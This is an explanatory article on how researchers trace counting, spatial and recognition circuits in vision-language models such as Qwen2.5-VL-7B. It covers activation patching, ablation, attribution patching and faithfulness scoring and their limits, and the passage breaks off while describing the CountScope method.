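# How vision-language models count, judge spatial relations and recognise objects: the reported circuits and how robust they are

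## How does a vision-language model answer a question about an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text in reply. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. Developers choose a VLM's architecture and training data, but the model learns any procedure it has for counting objects during training, and that procedure is encoded in billions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover such procedures by recording the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer and altering them to see what changes. Researchers have used these methods to study how VLMs count, judge spatial relations and recognise objects. Nearly all of this work uses models whose weights anyone can download, because the experiments need access to every intermediate value.

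Most vision-language models share a design that Neo, Ong and colleagues call the "adapter" style (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024). A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A small network, the projector, converts those vectors into the format the language decoder takes as input. The decoder then processes them together with the text and generates the answer. The decoder is by far the largest part. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much-studied open model, it holds more than 95% of the parameters.

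### From pixels to image tokens

Suppose Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is given a 448 × 448 pixel picture of three black dots on a white background and the prompt "How many dots?" The sizes below come from the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025).

The model first divides the image into a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch becomes a vector of 1,280 numbers, which the vision encoder's 32 layers update in turn. In most layers, a patch exchanges information only with others in the same window of eight by eight patches, to save computation. The other four layers connect all the patches, so each can receive information from every other.

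The vector for a patch of blank canvas may carry information about a dot some distance away. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in several Qwen and Gemma models, information about the order of objects appeared in the neighbouring background patches as well as in the patches showing the objects. An experimenter who edits only the vectors for the patches showing an object may therefore miss some of the information the encoder has recorded about it.

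The projector then joins the vectors of four adjacent patches and passes them through a two-layer network that outputs a single vector of 3,584 numbers, the width of the decoder. This turns the 1,024 patches into 256 image tokens, each corresponding to a region of 28 by 28 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 doesn't merge patches, so its 576 patches give 576 image tokens.

Neo and colleagues point out that the image tokens the projector outputs have no meaning when converted directly into vocabulary. The decoder can use them only because training has fitted the modules to each other. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, was trained. The developers first trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, keeping the other two modules fixed, and then trained all three together.

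### Inside the decoder

The decoder receives one sequence, usually a short system message followed by the 256 image tokens, then the question tokens and a few formatting tokens. The last prompt token is typically a formatting token that opens the model's turn. Each position keeps its own vector through all 28 layers.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector as the residual stream. A layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it:

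vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the residual stream at a position is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Because each part's contribution is a separate term in this sum, a researcher can remove or swap one term and let the later layers compute on the altered sum.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector for the position it is updating, and a key vector and a value vector for each position it may draw on. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, then rescales the results into weights that are positive and sum to one. It uses these weights to sum the values, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream. One position "attends to" another when the weight on the other's value is large. Qwen2.5-VL-7B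 has 28 heads in each decoder layer, 784 in total. A head working at the last prompt token might, for example, put most of its weight on the image tokens that cover the dots and copy information from them.

The other half of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it expands the position's 3,584 numbers into 18,944 intermediate values, called neurons, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result back to 3,584 numbers. An MLP can transform information that attention has moved to a position. The decoder has about 530,000 neurons and 784 attention heads. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

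After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last prompt token by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each of about 152,000 vocabulary entries. If "3" has the highest score, the answer will normally begin with "3". The model produces longer answers by repeating this process, one token at a time. For a one-token answer, any image information that affects the answer has to reach the last prompt token before the final layer.

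### The image comes before the question

The decoder normally uses a causal mask, which gives every later position an attention weight of zero, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Image tokens enter the decoder left to right and top to bottom, as *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) describes. Within the decoder, a token from the top row therefore cannot draw on the tokens for a dot lower in the image, although the encoder may already have given it information about that dot.

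An image token cannot use information from a question that comes after the image, so the vectors at the 256 image positions are the same whether the prompt asks for the number of dots or their colour. Any computation specific to the question must happen at the question's tokens or later.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured what changes when the question comes before the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this order shifted the vectors of the image tokens, making them correspond more closely to words in the question. A question placed after the image did not have this effect. But on NaturalBench, which gives credit for a group of linked visual questions only if every answer is right, the model scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with it last. When the question came first, hundreds of image tokens separated it from the answer, and it received less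 than half as much attention from the final position. Four of the five models tested scored lower with the question first; the exception was Gemma-3-27B. Most developers recommend putting the image first.

The order also affects how image information reaches the final position. Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the final position of Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to the image at every decoder layer. Accuracy on 250 yes/no questions did not change when the question came after the image, but it fell by 9.6 percentage points when the question came first. Question tokens that follow the image can attend to it and pass information on, so the final position does not always need to attend to the image directly. The test is weak, though, because the model answered only about 58% of these questions correctly before the blocking, which left little accuracy to lose.

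Some models depart from the standard arrangement:

- In Gemma 3, image tokens attend to one another in both directions, but they still cannot attend to a question that follows, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains.
- *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a real exception. That model applies no causal mask across the image and the prompt, so its image tokens can draw on the question even though they precede it.
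- Qwen3-VL takes vectors from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them at the first three decoder layers, which means that visual information does not all enter at the bottom.
- Qwen3.5-2B has ordinary attention in only six of its 24 decoder layers, according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026). The other 18 use linear attention, a cheaper variant that compresses earlier tokens into a running summary.

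A circuit traced in one of these designs need not have a counterpart in another.

### What counts as a circuit

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, define a circuit as a minimal subset of interconnected model components that performs the computations a specific task requires. The components are whole attention heads and single MLP neurons, each at a particular position in the sequence. A circuit for counting dots might include, for example, one head at the last prompt token and several neurons at certain image tokens. Across the three models they studied (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B), the circuits for visual tasks contained on average 15% of all components.

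Researchers use the word more loosely than the definition suggests, and it helps to separate four claims that a paper about circuits might make.

The weakest claim is that information is present at some place in the model. For example, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, on activations (the vectors that part of the model produces for given inputs) and finds that it can tell three dots from five. This does not show that the model uses the information. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) note in *Counting Circuits* that on simple synthetic pictures a probe can reach over 99% accuracy at counting before the VLM has processed the input. In that case, the probe itself computes the count from the pixels.

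A stronger claim is that changing the information changes the answer. Che and colleagues recorded activations while the model processed a picture with, for example, five dots. They then copied those activations into the model as it processed a matching picture with three dots, and checked whether the answer became "five". This technique, called activation patching, shows that the altered activations can influence the count under the conditions tested. It does not show what else the model needs to produce the count, or whether patching a different set of activations would have had the same effect.

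An even stronger claim is that a listed set of parts suffices for the task. Researchers test this by disabling every other part and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Nikankin and colleagues required a circuit to retain more than 80% of the full model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Even then, the listed parts may not be necessary, because large models contain redundant routes to the same output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, states that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

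The hardest claim to support is that researchers know which algorithm those parts run. A model could arrive at "3" by keeping a tally as it processes the image tokens, by adding up evidence from all of them in one step, or by matching the picture to familiar arrangements of three. A list of heads that passes the 80% test is compatible with any of these. To choose between them, a researcher has to state what each part computes and test the predictions that follow. For example, if a head carries only the count, replacing its activation with one from any other picture of three dots should not change the answer.

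Many papers with "circuit" in the title, including Che and colleagues' *Counting Circuits*, establish only that changing certain activations changes the answer. Che and colleagues write that isolating complete circuits in large VLMs is intractable because of the models' size and their redundant backup heads, so they reasonably look for the individual heads that matter most instead.

The habit extends beyond VLMs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with what the papers' methods could support. About half the claims could be read as going further than the method allowed, and in papers on circuit discovery the average share was 64%. Language models did most of the grading, and a verb such as "encodes" was enough to count as a strong claim, so the figures are better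 evidence of loose wording than of bad science. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten well-known, hand-picked papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five of them used scores, such as the share of performance a circuit retains, as evidence for causal claims without stating what else would have to be true for the scores to count as support.

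### Why researchers chose these abilities

Counting, spatial relations and recognition suit this kind of experiment because the answer can be one word. The scores at the last prompt token then reflect the whole decision, and a program can check the answer. Che and colleagues told the model to answer with the number only. Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts with single-word answers and fitted every prompt for a task to one template, so that a given position always held the same type of token.

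Researchers can also easily make two images that differ in a single fact. A script can draw three dots, then redraw them in the same places with two more. For a spatial question, two objects can swap sides. For recognition, Neo and colleagues covered one object in each photograph with noise and kept only the images where the model named the object in the original but not in the altered version. When the two images otherwise match, a difference in the model's activations probably relates to the fact that changed.

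Anyone can check a model's answers on these tasks by looking at the picture, and the models make enough mistakes that researchers have errors as well as successes to explain. Che and colleagues found that, on pictures of one to ten black dots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the exact number 76% of the time and came within one of it 96% of the time. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the exact number only 24% of the time.

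## How do researchers find a circuit and test it?

If a VLM answers "3" for a picture of three black dots and "5" for the same picture with two more dots added, its activations must differ somewhere in a way that produces the two answers. Researchers look for that difference either by reading the activations or by changing them and seeing how the answer changes.

### Probes and the logit lens

To train a probe for counting, a researcher runs the model on many pictures of dots, saves the activation at one layer and position for each picture, and fits a classifier to predict the number of dots from that activation. Since a probe can work out the count of plain dots by itself, a sensible control is to train the same probe on the model's input and see how much better it does on the deeper activations. Even if it does better, the model may not use the information.

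The logit lens, which needs no training, multiplies the residual stream vector at an intermediate layer by the matrix the model normally applies after its last layer. This gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. Che and colleagues apply it at the last prompt token and track how highly the correct number ranks from layer to layer. They also built HeadLens, a version for single attention heads. It sets the outputs of all the other heads in a layer to zero, passes the remaining head's output through the layer's output matrix, and converts the result into words.

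The logit lens can only find information that is already close to the model's output format. If "3" ranks low at layer 10, the count may be absent or the layer may store it in another form. A high rank doesn't show that the vector being read caused the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, distinguishes the logit lens, which reads the internal state, from activation patching, which intervenes on it.

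### Activation patching

For the two dot pictures, patching works like this:

1. Run the model on the five-dot picture and save its activations.
2. Run it on the three-dot picture and record the logit difference, here the score for "3" minus the score for "5".
3. Run the three-dot picture again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one. Later layers then compute on the altered value.
4. Record the new logit difference, and repeat for other layers, positions or heads.

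Che and colleagues patched whole groups of tokens, such as all the image tokens, and measured how often the answer changed to the other picture's number, which they call the overwrite rate. For single heads, they used the change in logit difference and treated a head as important if its score was above 0.05.

The choice of measure affects which parts of the model look important. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference because each part adds to it more or less independently. Probabilities are harder to interpret because adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Counting flipped answers is cruder still, because if ten heads each contribute a little, patching any one of them may flip nothing. However, a patch that damages the model in general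 can also shrink the logit difference between two answers, so it helps to check each answer's logit separately.

The direction of copying also matters. Noising copies activations from the counterfactual run into the clean run to test whether the model needs the originals. Denoising copies clean activations into the counterfactual run to test whether they are enough to restore the original answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show why the two can give different results. Suppose part C works only if parts A and B both do. Noising either A or B breaks the answer, which shows that both are needed, but denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer because B is still wrong. If C needs only one of the two, noising A alone has no effect because B still works, while denoising either one restores the answer.

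A successful patch doesn't necessarily show where the model does the counting. An activation from layer 20 reflects everything the first 20 layers did with the five-dot picture, so patching it may change the answer even if the model finished counting at layer 12. To narrow down the location, researchers use path patching, which changes only what one later part of the model receives from one earlier part.

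Patching also misses parts of the model that do the same thing in both runs. For example, some parts may establish that the question calls for a number. Because they do this for both pictures, swapping their activations doesn't change the answer, however much the model depends on them.

### Choosing the second image

A researcher can replace one name in a sentence with another and keep the rest. It is less obvious what to replace in a photograph, and the earliest work on VLMs used random noise.

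In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) studied BLIP, an older VLM whose question encoder draws on the image through separate cross-attention layers. They asked it about colours in photographs, the type of question it answered best (80% correct). To corrupt the run, they multiplied the vectors of all 577 image patches by random noise. They then restored one clean state at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Restoring a state made much difference only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three of the answer decoder's 12. They suggested that BLIP might process vision and language separately until the end, or that the last layers might override weaker effects from earlier ones.

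The noise itself may have produced the pattern. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of photographs that differ in one labelled element, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass. These pairs revealed large effects in the middle-layer MLPs of both BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, while noise again identified only the final MLP layers.

Part of their argument is circular. They find the middle-layer result more credible partly because studies of text models had found middle layers important, but one thing patching should be used to test is whether VLMs resemble text models in this respect. A second check is more convincing. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to change one element of a photograph, for example turning a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair. Patching BLIP with these pairs of original and edited images gave nearly the same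 pattern as patching it with pairs of real photographs.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with word swaps in text models. When GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, recalled facts, the peak effect in the MLPs was two to five times higher with noise than with word swaps. In GPT-2 small, the attention heads that appeared important differed between the two methods, and one head largely lost its usual attention pattern under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes activations outside the model's normal range, though they call their evidence tentative. Golovanevsky and colleagues cite the paper as showing that noise gives "illusory" results, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

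Noise would be a poor tool for studying counting even if it left the model working normally. It destroys the objects, their colours and their positions along with their number, so a restored activation could matter for any of these. It also gives no definite wrong answer to use in the logit difference. The results depend on the strength of the noise too. Palit and colleagues tried a range of strengths and chose a middle value, because weak noise made the patching trivial and strong noise made recovery impossible.

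Matched pairs avoid these problems when the match is close, which is easier to achieve with drawn dots than with photographs. In a pair of photographs, the grass behind the goat differs, and an image generator may add flaws such as extra fingers. Even the dot pictures differ in more than number, since five dots contain more black than three of the same size. A part that measures total black area would therefore pass the patching test for counting. Making the five dots smaller, so that both pictures contain the same amount of black, would help show whether the part responds to number or to area.

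### Ablation and attention knockout

Patching swaps one piece of information for another. Ablation removes a part's contribution and asks whether the model can do without it, but the researcher still has to put something in its place:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero.
- **Mean ablation** uses its average over many inputs.
- **Counterfactual ablation**, also called resample ablation, uses its value on another input, such as the five-dot picture.

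Setting a part's activation to zero may make later layers fail even if the part is unimportant, because the part may never produce zero in normal use. Its average activation is usually closer to normal. An activation from a real picture is closer still, but combining it with activations from a different picture can create a state that no single image would produce.

The three replacements also remove different things. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a tiny transformer built from a known program, which computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection is included in the circuit, but counterfactual ablation replaces it with an identical copy, which changes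 nothing, so the connection is left out. Likewise, a counting circuit found with zero ablation could include the parts that make the model answer with a number at all, while one found by swapping in another dot picture would omit them.

Attention knockout blocks a route between parts of the model while leaving the parts themselves working. Before an attention head converts its scores into weights, the researcher sets the scores for chosen positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The blocking experiment by Abhinandan and colleagues was an attention knockout. If accuracy falls, the model was probably using the blocked route, but if accuracy holds, the information may have taken another one. The remaining weights must still sum to one, so a knockout also increases the head's attention to the other positions. Blocking a similar share of attention to unrelated tokens is a useful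 control.

### Estimating effects with gradients

Testing every part separately soon becomes impractical as models grow. GPT-2 small already has 32,491 connections between its parts (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 300-token prompt produces about 160 million neuron activations in the decoder, and patching each one requires a separate run.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each part of the model, using a single backward pass. That pass gives a gradient for every part, which is how quickly the logit difference changes as the part's activation changes. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the clean and counterfactual activations estimates how much patching that part would change the logit difference.

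The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes in a straight line, and often it doesn't. Near the clean input it may be flat, so that a small change to an important part has no effect. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several blends of the two inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. Nikankin and colleagues use this version for VLMs. They score each part *u* as follows:

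score(u) = | (a′ − a) × (1/k) × Σ gradient of LD with respect to a, at input eᵢ |

where eᵢ = e′ + (i/k)(e − e′), for i = 1 to k

Here a and a′ are the part's activations on the clean and counterfactual prompts, LD is the logit difference, and e and e′ are the two prompts' input embeddings. Nikankin and colleagues use k = 5, so the model processes four blends and the clean prompt. Taking the absolute value keeps parts that work against the right answer as well as parts that favour it.

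Suppose an activation is 3 on the clean image and 1 on the counterfactual, and the five gradients are 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, with the last taken at the clean image. Their average is 1, so the score is |(1 − 3) × 1| = 2. Using only the gradient at the clean image would give a score of zero and miss the part.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the two inputs have to line up token by token. Two images of the same size meet this requirement, but blends of their embeddings don't correspond to any real picture.

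On six language tasks with GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits chosen with integrated gradients kept at least as much of the model's performance as those chosen with a single gradient. Circuits chosen by actual patching sometimes did better than either.

*AtP* (2024) describes two other ways in which gradients miss important parts. When an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one position, small changes barely move that weight, although a full patch might. And when a part has large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the total look like zero. The paper addresses the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly, and the second by dropping some of the gradient paths at random to break the cancellation.

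Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to the layers after the patched part. They calculate a correction from the curvature of the logit difference in the direction of the patch, then divide it by the original estimate. If the ratio is close to 1, the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. Adding the correction in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested only text models. In any model, a researcher can rank the parts with gradients and then patch the top-ranked ones directly. This removes the approximation for every part that a conclusion depends on, but it doesn't recover important parts that the ranking missed.

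### Attribution graphs and steering

If a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, heads and neurons may be the wrong units to study. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the MLPs in Gemma-3-4B with transcoders. A transcoder is a wider network trained to reproduce the output of one MLP with only a few units active at a time, 48 in this paper. These units are called features, and researchers hope that each one stands for one recognisable thing, such as a shape or a word.

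They then build an attribution graph for a single prompt. They hold the attention weights and the scaling factors at the values they take on that prompt, which makes the rest of the computation linear. A feature's contribution to a later one is then its activation times a fixed weight, and each feature's input is exactly the sum of the contributions it receives. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce appears in the graph as a separate error node.

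The graph explains one answer in detail but leaves some large gaps. Because the attention weights are fixed, it can show what a head copied from the dots but not why the head attended to them. Error nodes carry information that nobody has interpreted. Features on image tokens are also hard to name, so Yang and colleagues rely on maps of where the vision encoder attends. Human experts then group the features into a circuit, and other experts might group them differently.

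Researchers can check such an interpretation by steering, which means adding a direction to an activation and seeing whether the answer changes as expected. For counting, the direction could be the average activation on five-dot pictures minus the average on three-dot pictures. Yang and colleagues steer with features: they choose a new value for a feature, subtract its current value, multiply the difference by the feature's output vector and add the result to the residual stream. If the answer changes, the direction can influence it, but the model may not use that direction without steering. Adding a large vector can also create activations the model would never produce. Yang and colleagues steer the version of Gemma that contains the transcoders, so how far their results apply to the original model depends on how well the transcoders imitate it.

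### Scoring a candidate circuit

A ranking of parts becomes a circuit once the researcher decides how many to keep. Nikankin and colleagues divide their prompts into one set for finding the circuit and another for testing it. They try circuits of increasing size, starting with the top 0.1% of parts, and keep the smallest that passes the test. For each test prompt they pick a random counterfactual with a different answer, and give every part outside the circuit its activation from that counterfactual. The score is called faithfulness:

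faithfulness = (LD with the circuit alone − LD with everything ablated) / (LD of the full model − LD with everything ablated)

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 in favour of "3" on the three-dot picture. Replacing every part's value with its value on the five-dot picture changes the difference to −4, in favour of "5". The candidate circuit alone gives 2.4. Its faithfulness is then (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.8, which is the threshold Nikankin and colleagues use.

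A score of 0 on this scale corresponds to a model that confidently gives the other picture's answer, so a circuit with no preference between "3" and "5" (a logit difference of 0) scores 0.5. Miller and colleagues use an older definition, which divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. By that definition, the example circuit scores 2.4 / 4, or 60%. A reader who sees only "80% faithful" can't tell which definition was used.

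A circuit's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. The clearest example is the best-known circuit in a language model, which GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The researchers who first traced this circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues rescored it using other reasonable testing methods. The score fell when they ablated with activations from single prompts instead of averages, or at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. It rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, in one version to a median well over 100%. Other combinations gave scores below zero.

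Scores above 100% are possible partly because some heads lower the model's score for the right answer, so a circuit without them can outperform the full model. Averages also hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts, which can happen when the full model barely prefers one answer and the formula divides by a number close to zero. Nikankin and colleagues compute a ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios, so their scores can have the same problem.

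A circuit's score also depends on whether the test covers parts or connections. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's parts raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the connections the search had selected. In the case Miller and colleagues studied, testing connections gave the higher score, so there is no simple way to convert one score into the other. Nikankin and colleagues' VLM circuits are lists of parts with their connections intact, so a high score supports the choice of parts but doesn't show how information moves between them.

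Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation is part of the definition of the task. They advise researchers to report it exactly and to test a circuit at the level of detail in its description, which means testing connections if the description lists connections, and particular positions if it names them. Reporting how much the results vary across images would also help.

### Parts that cover for each other

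In the GPT-2 circuit, certain heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers disable these heads, others that had been mostly inactive start copying the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backup heads compensate for about 70% of the lost effect, so a head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.3.

Ablating a head together with its suspected backups can expose the effect, as can denoising, which tests whether a part is enough on its own. Reading a head's direct contribution with a tool like HeadLens avoids the problem because it disables nothing, so no backup is triggered, but it misses anything the head contributes through later layers.

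Backup heads are one example of how the effect of one part can depend on what another is doing. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how much patching one part at a time can miss because of such interactions. For the simplest kind of connection, and for mechanisms that cubic functions can describe, it leaves 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of possible mechanisms untested with two parts and 71.4% with five, and a VLM circuit has far more than five.

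Their remedy is to measure the later part's effect twice, once with the earlier part unchanged and once after changing it. For one pair of heads in the GPT-2 circuit, changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring for that pair, but they regard the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

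### Different circuits can pass the same test

More than one circuit can score well on the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete the sentence about John and Mary, and penalised each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. They found two circuits that both chose the right name every time with everything else set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Removing either circuit from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Each circuit therefore looked both sufficient and necessary by the usual criteria.

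Chen and colleagues distinguish this from backup heads, which take over only after damage. They argue that the model supports several mechanisms at once in normal operation. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because an unrestricted search over some 32,000 connections might assemble a working circuit that the intact model hardly uses. Either way, passing a faithfulness test doesn't show that a circuit is *the* circuit for a task.

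Low overlap can also make two circuits seem more different than they are. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia text models for the same copying task, varying how common the words were. Circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but each circuit generally also worked when tested on the other kinds of words. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

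Hanna and colleagues found that circuits sharing most of their parts with a reference circuit could still differ in how much of the model's behaviour they preserved. Comparing two circuits therefore requires running each on the other's inputs, as Makou and colleagues did. In six small transformers that used separate parts for two different rules, their tests correctly detected that the circuits differed both in their connections and in what they could do.

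## How does a count get from the image to the answer?

A model that answers "5" for a picture of five dots could reach that answer in at least two ways. It could gather evidence from all the dots in a single step, so that more dots produce a stronger signal. Or it could keep a running tally, in which the second dot's image token holds "2", the third holds "3", and the answer comes from the last dot's token.

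Two research groups have studied how counting works inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Che and colleagues traced when the count leaves the image tokens and which attention heads move it. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) read counts out of individual tokens and concluded that the model keeps a tally.

### From the image tokens to the last prompt token

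Che and colleagues patched 100 pairs of dot pictures at each decoder layer, one group of tokens at a time. The groups were the system message, the image tokens, the marker that closes the image, the user's instruction, the last prompt token and the generated tokens.

Before layer 15, copying the image tokens changed the answer to the other picture's number at a high, steady rate. From layer 15 the rate fell sharply, and copying the last prompt token began to change the answer instead, with the largest effect at layer 23. Che and colleagues call this a handover and place it in layers 15 to 22. Copying the system message or the instruction made almost no difference, so the count seems to go straight from the image tokens to the last prompt token. That may not be true of every question or model. When Abhinandan and colleagues stopped the final position of Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to the image,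 its accuracy on yes/no questions held up.

With the logit lens, the right number began to appear among the ten highest-scoring words between layers 19 and 26, and it ranked first only at layers 27 and 28. The last prompt token therefore controls the answer several layers before the output matrix reliably decodes the number from it.

The patching result is less informative for the early layers than for the later ones. Copying all the image tokens at the bottom of the decoder gives the model the other picture, so the answer has to change. The same effect at layer 10 shows only that later positions have not yet received all the information they need from the image tokens. Those tokens could already hold a finished count, or they could hold five separate dots that have not yet been counted. The fall after layer 15 is better evidence because it shows at what depth the information moves to later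 positions.

Patching the marker that closes the image could have helped decide between these possibilities. The marker can draw on every image token before it, so it is a natural place for a model to store a total. Che and colleagues tested it as a separate group but drew no conclusion from the result.

Che and colleagues also trained a probe on the average of the image tokens that cover the objects, excluding the background. Averaging five similar vectors gives nearly the same result as averaging three, so the probe can read the count only if each object token holds some information about the whole set. Its accuracy started low and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23. They take this as support for the handover, but the count becomes easier to read from the object tokens just as those tokens lose their influence on the answer. Part of what the probe reads may therefore be information the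 answer no longer depends on.

### The heads that move the count

Che and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, and 43 of the 784 passed their importance threshold of 0.05. They then sorted the influential heads by where each one attends and by which words HeadLens produces from that head's output.

The output of a head in the middle of the decoder is not in the model's output format, so HeadLens includes a trained translator for each of the 28 layers. Each translator learns to turn its layer's whole attention output into an approximation of the model's final word scores, and HeadLens then applies it to one head's output at a time. In the paper's example, the top word for head 23 in layer 19 is the Chinese character for "three".

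HeadLens shares one translator across each layer, which helps prevent the translator from predicting the answer from whatever happens to correlate with it. An older method, AttentionLens, trains a separate translator for every head, and each is flexible enough to do this. On 2,000 pictures of coloured polygons, the top word from AttentionLens matched the model's answer 41% of the time for the average head, compared with 16% for HeadLens. HeadLens still has a milder version of the weakness, since its translators are also trained to predict the final output, and on whole layers rather than single heads. Both methods identify heads 24, 25 and 26 in layer 26, which have the three highest importance scores.

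Che and colleagues describe four kinds of head. Cross-modal routing heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend strongly to the image and start to turn image information into number words. Counting aggregation heads come later, attend less to the image and work with information that earlier layers have already moved. Their top word is often the right number. The table shows some of the highest-scoring heads.

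| Head | Importance score | Attention on the image | Share of that on objects | Top word is the right number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.80 | 3% | 3% | 55% |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.72 | 31% | 2% | 77% |
| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.52 | 94% | 13% | 3% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 0.39 | 90% | 26% | 0% |
| Layer 22, head 13 | 0.29 | 54% | 9% | 48% |
| Layer 19, head 23 | 0.15 | 54% | 11% | 14% |
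| Layer 19, head 17 | 0.10 | 94% | 48% | 5% |

Routing and aggregation heads are not clearly distinct. The main text of *Counting Circuits* requires a routing head to produce number words, but the appendix describes routing heads as not directly encoding numbers. Head 13 in layer 22 gives more than half its attention to the image and produces the right number 48% of the time, so it fits both categories. The heads may do a single job gradually, with later ones producing a clearer number than earlier ones.

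Visual grounding heads are mainly in layer 1. They attend to the objects, and HeadLens decodes their output into words for colour and shape. The 20 heads that scored highest in patching are all in layer 16 or above, but patching was unlikely to find the grounding heads because the dots are black and round in both pictures. The evidence that these heads play a role in counting is where they attend and the words HeadLens produces.

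The last kind, awareness heads, has two examples. Head 8 in layer 26 produces "1" whenever the picture contains any object, which Che and colleagues interpret as detecting existence. Head 19 in layer 23 produces "unnecessary" alongside numbers for a single dot, and Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" for larger numbers. They call this head difficulty-aware, but difficulty and number rise together in these pictures, so it could be responding to number. A picture of three barely visible dots would separate difficulty from number.

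Che and colleagues' count of 43 heads and their list of the top 20 probably come from two different measurements. They obtained the count by patching, but they label the scores in the list as coming from ablation. The twentieth head scores 0.054, so if both came from the same measurement, the other 23 heads would have to score between 0.050 and 0.054. That is unlikely given how widely the top 20 scores are spaced.

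Che and colleagues don't report testing the 43 heads together. They consider a complete circuit intractable, but a joint test of the heads they had already found would have taken fairly little compute. They could have patched all 43 at once to see how often the answer changed, or ablated the other 741 and measured faithfulness. In the closest test they report, they sharpened the attention of the routing and aggregation heads together in a fine-tuned model, which raised its accuracy on generated photographs from 82.3% to 84.8%. That small gain doesn't show that the heads are sufficient for counting or that the model needs them. The list also contains no MLPs, which could perform much of the conversion from a visual signal to a number.

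### Reading a number from one token

Hasani and colleagues started from the tokens instead of the heads. They found the logit lens too noisy for numbers, especially in images, and built a tool called CountScope that uses the model's own answer as the readout. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a picture, for example one with five squares, and save the activations at the third square.
2. Prepare a very simple second input, with a placeholder object and a question asking how many there are.
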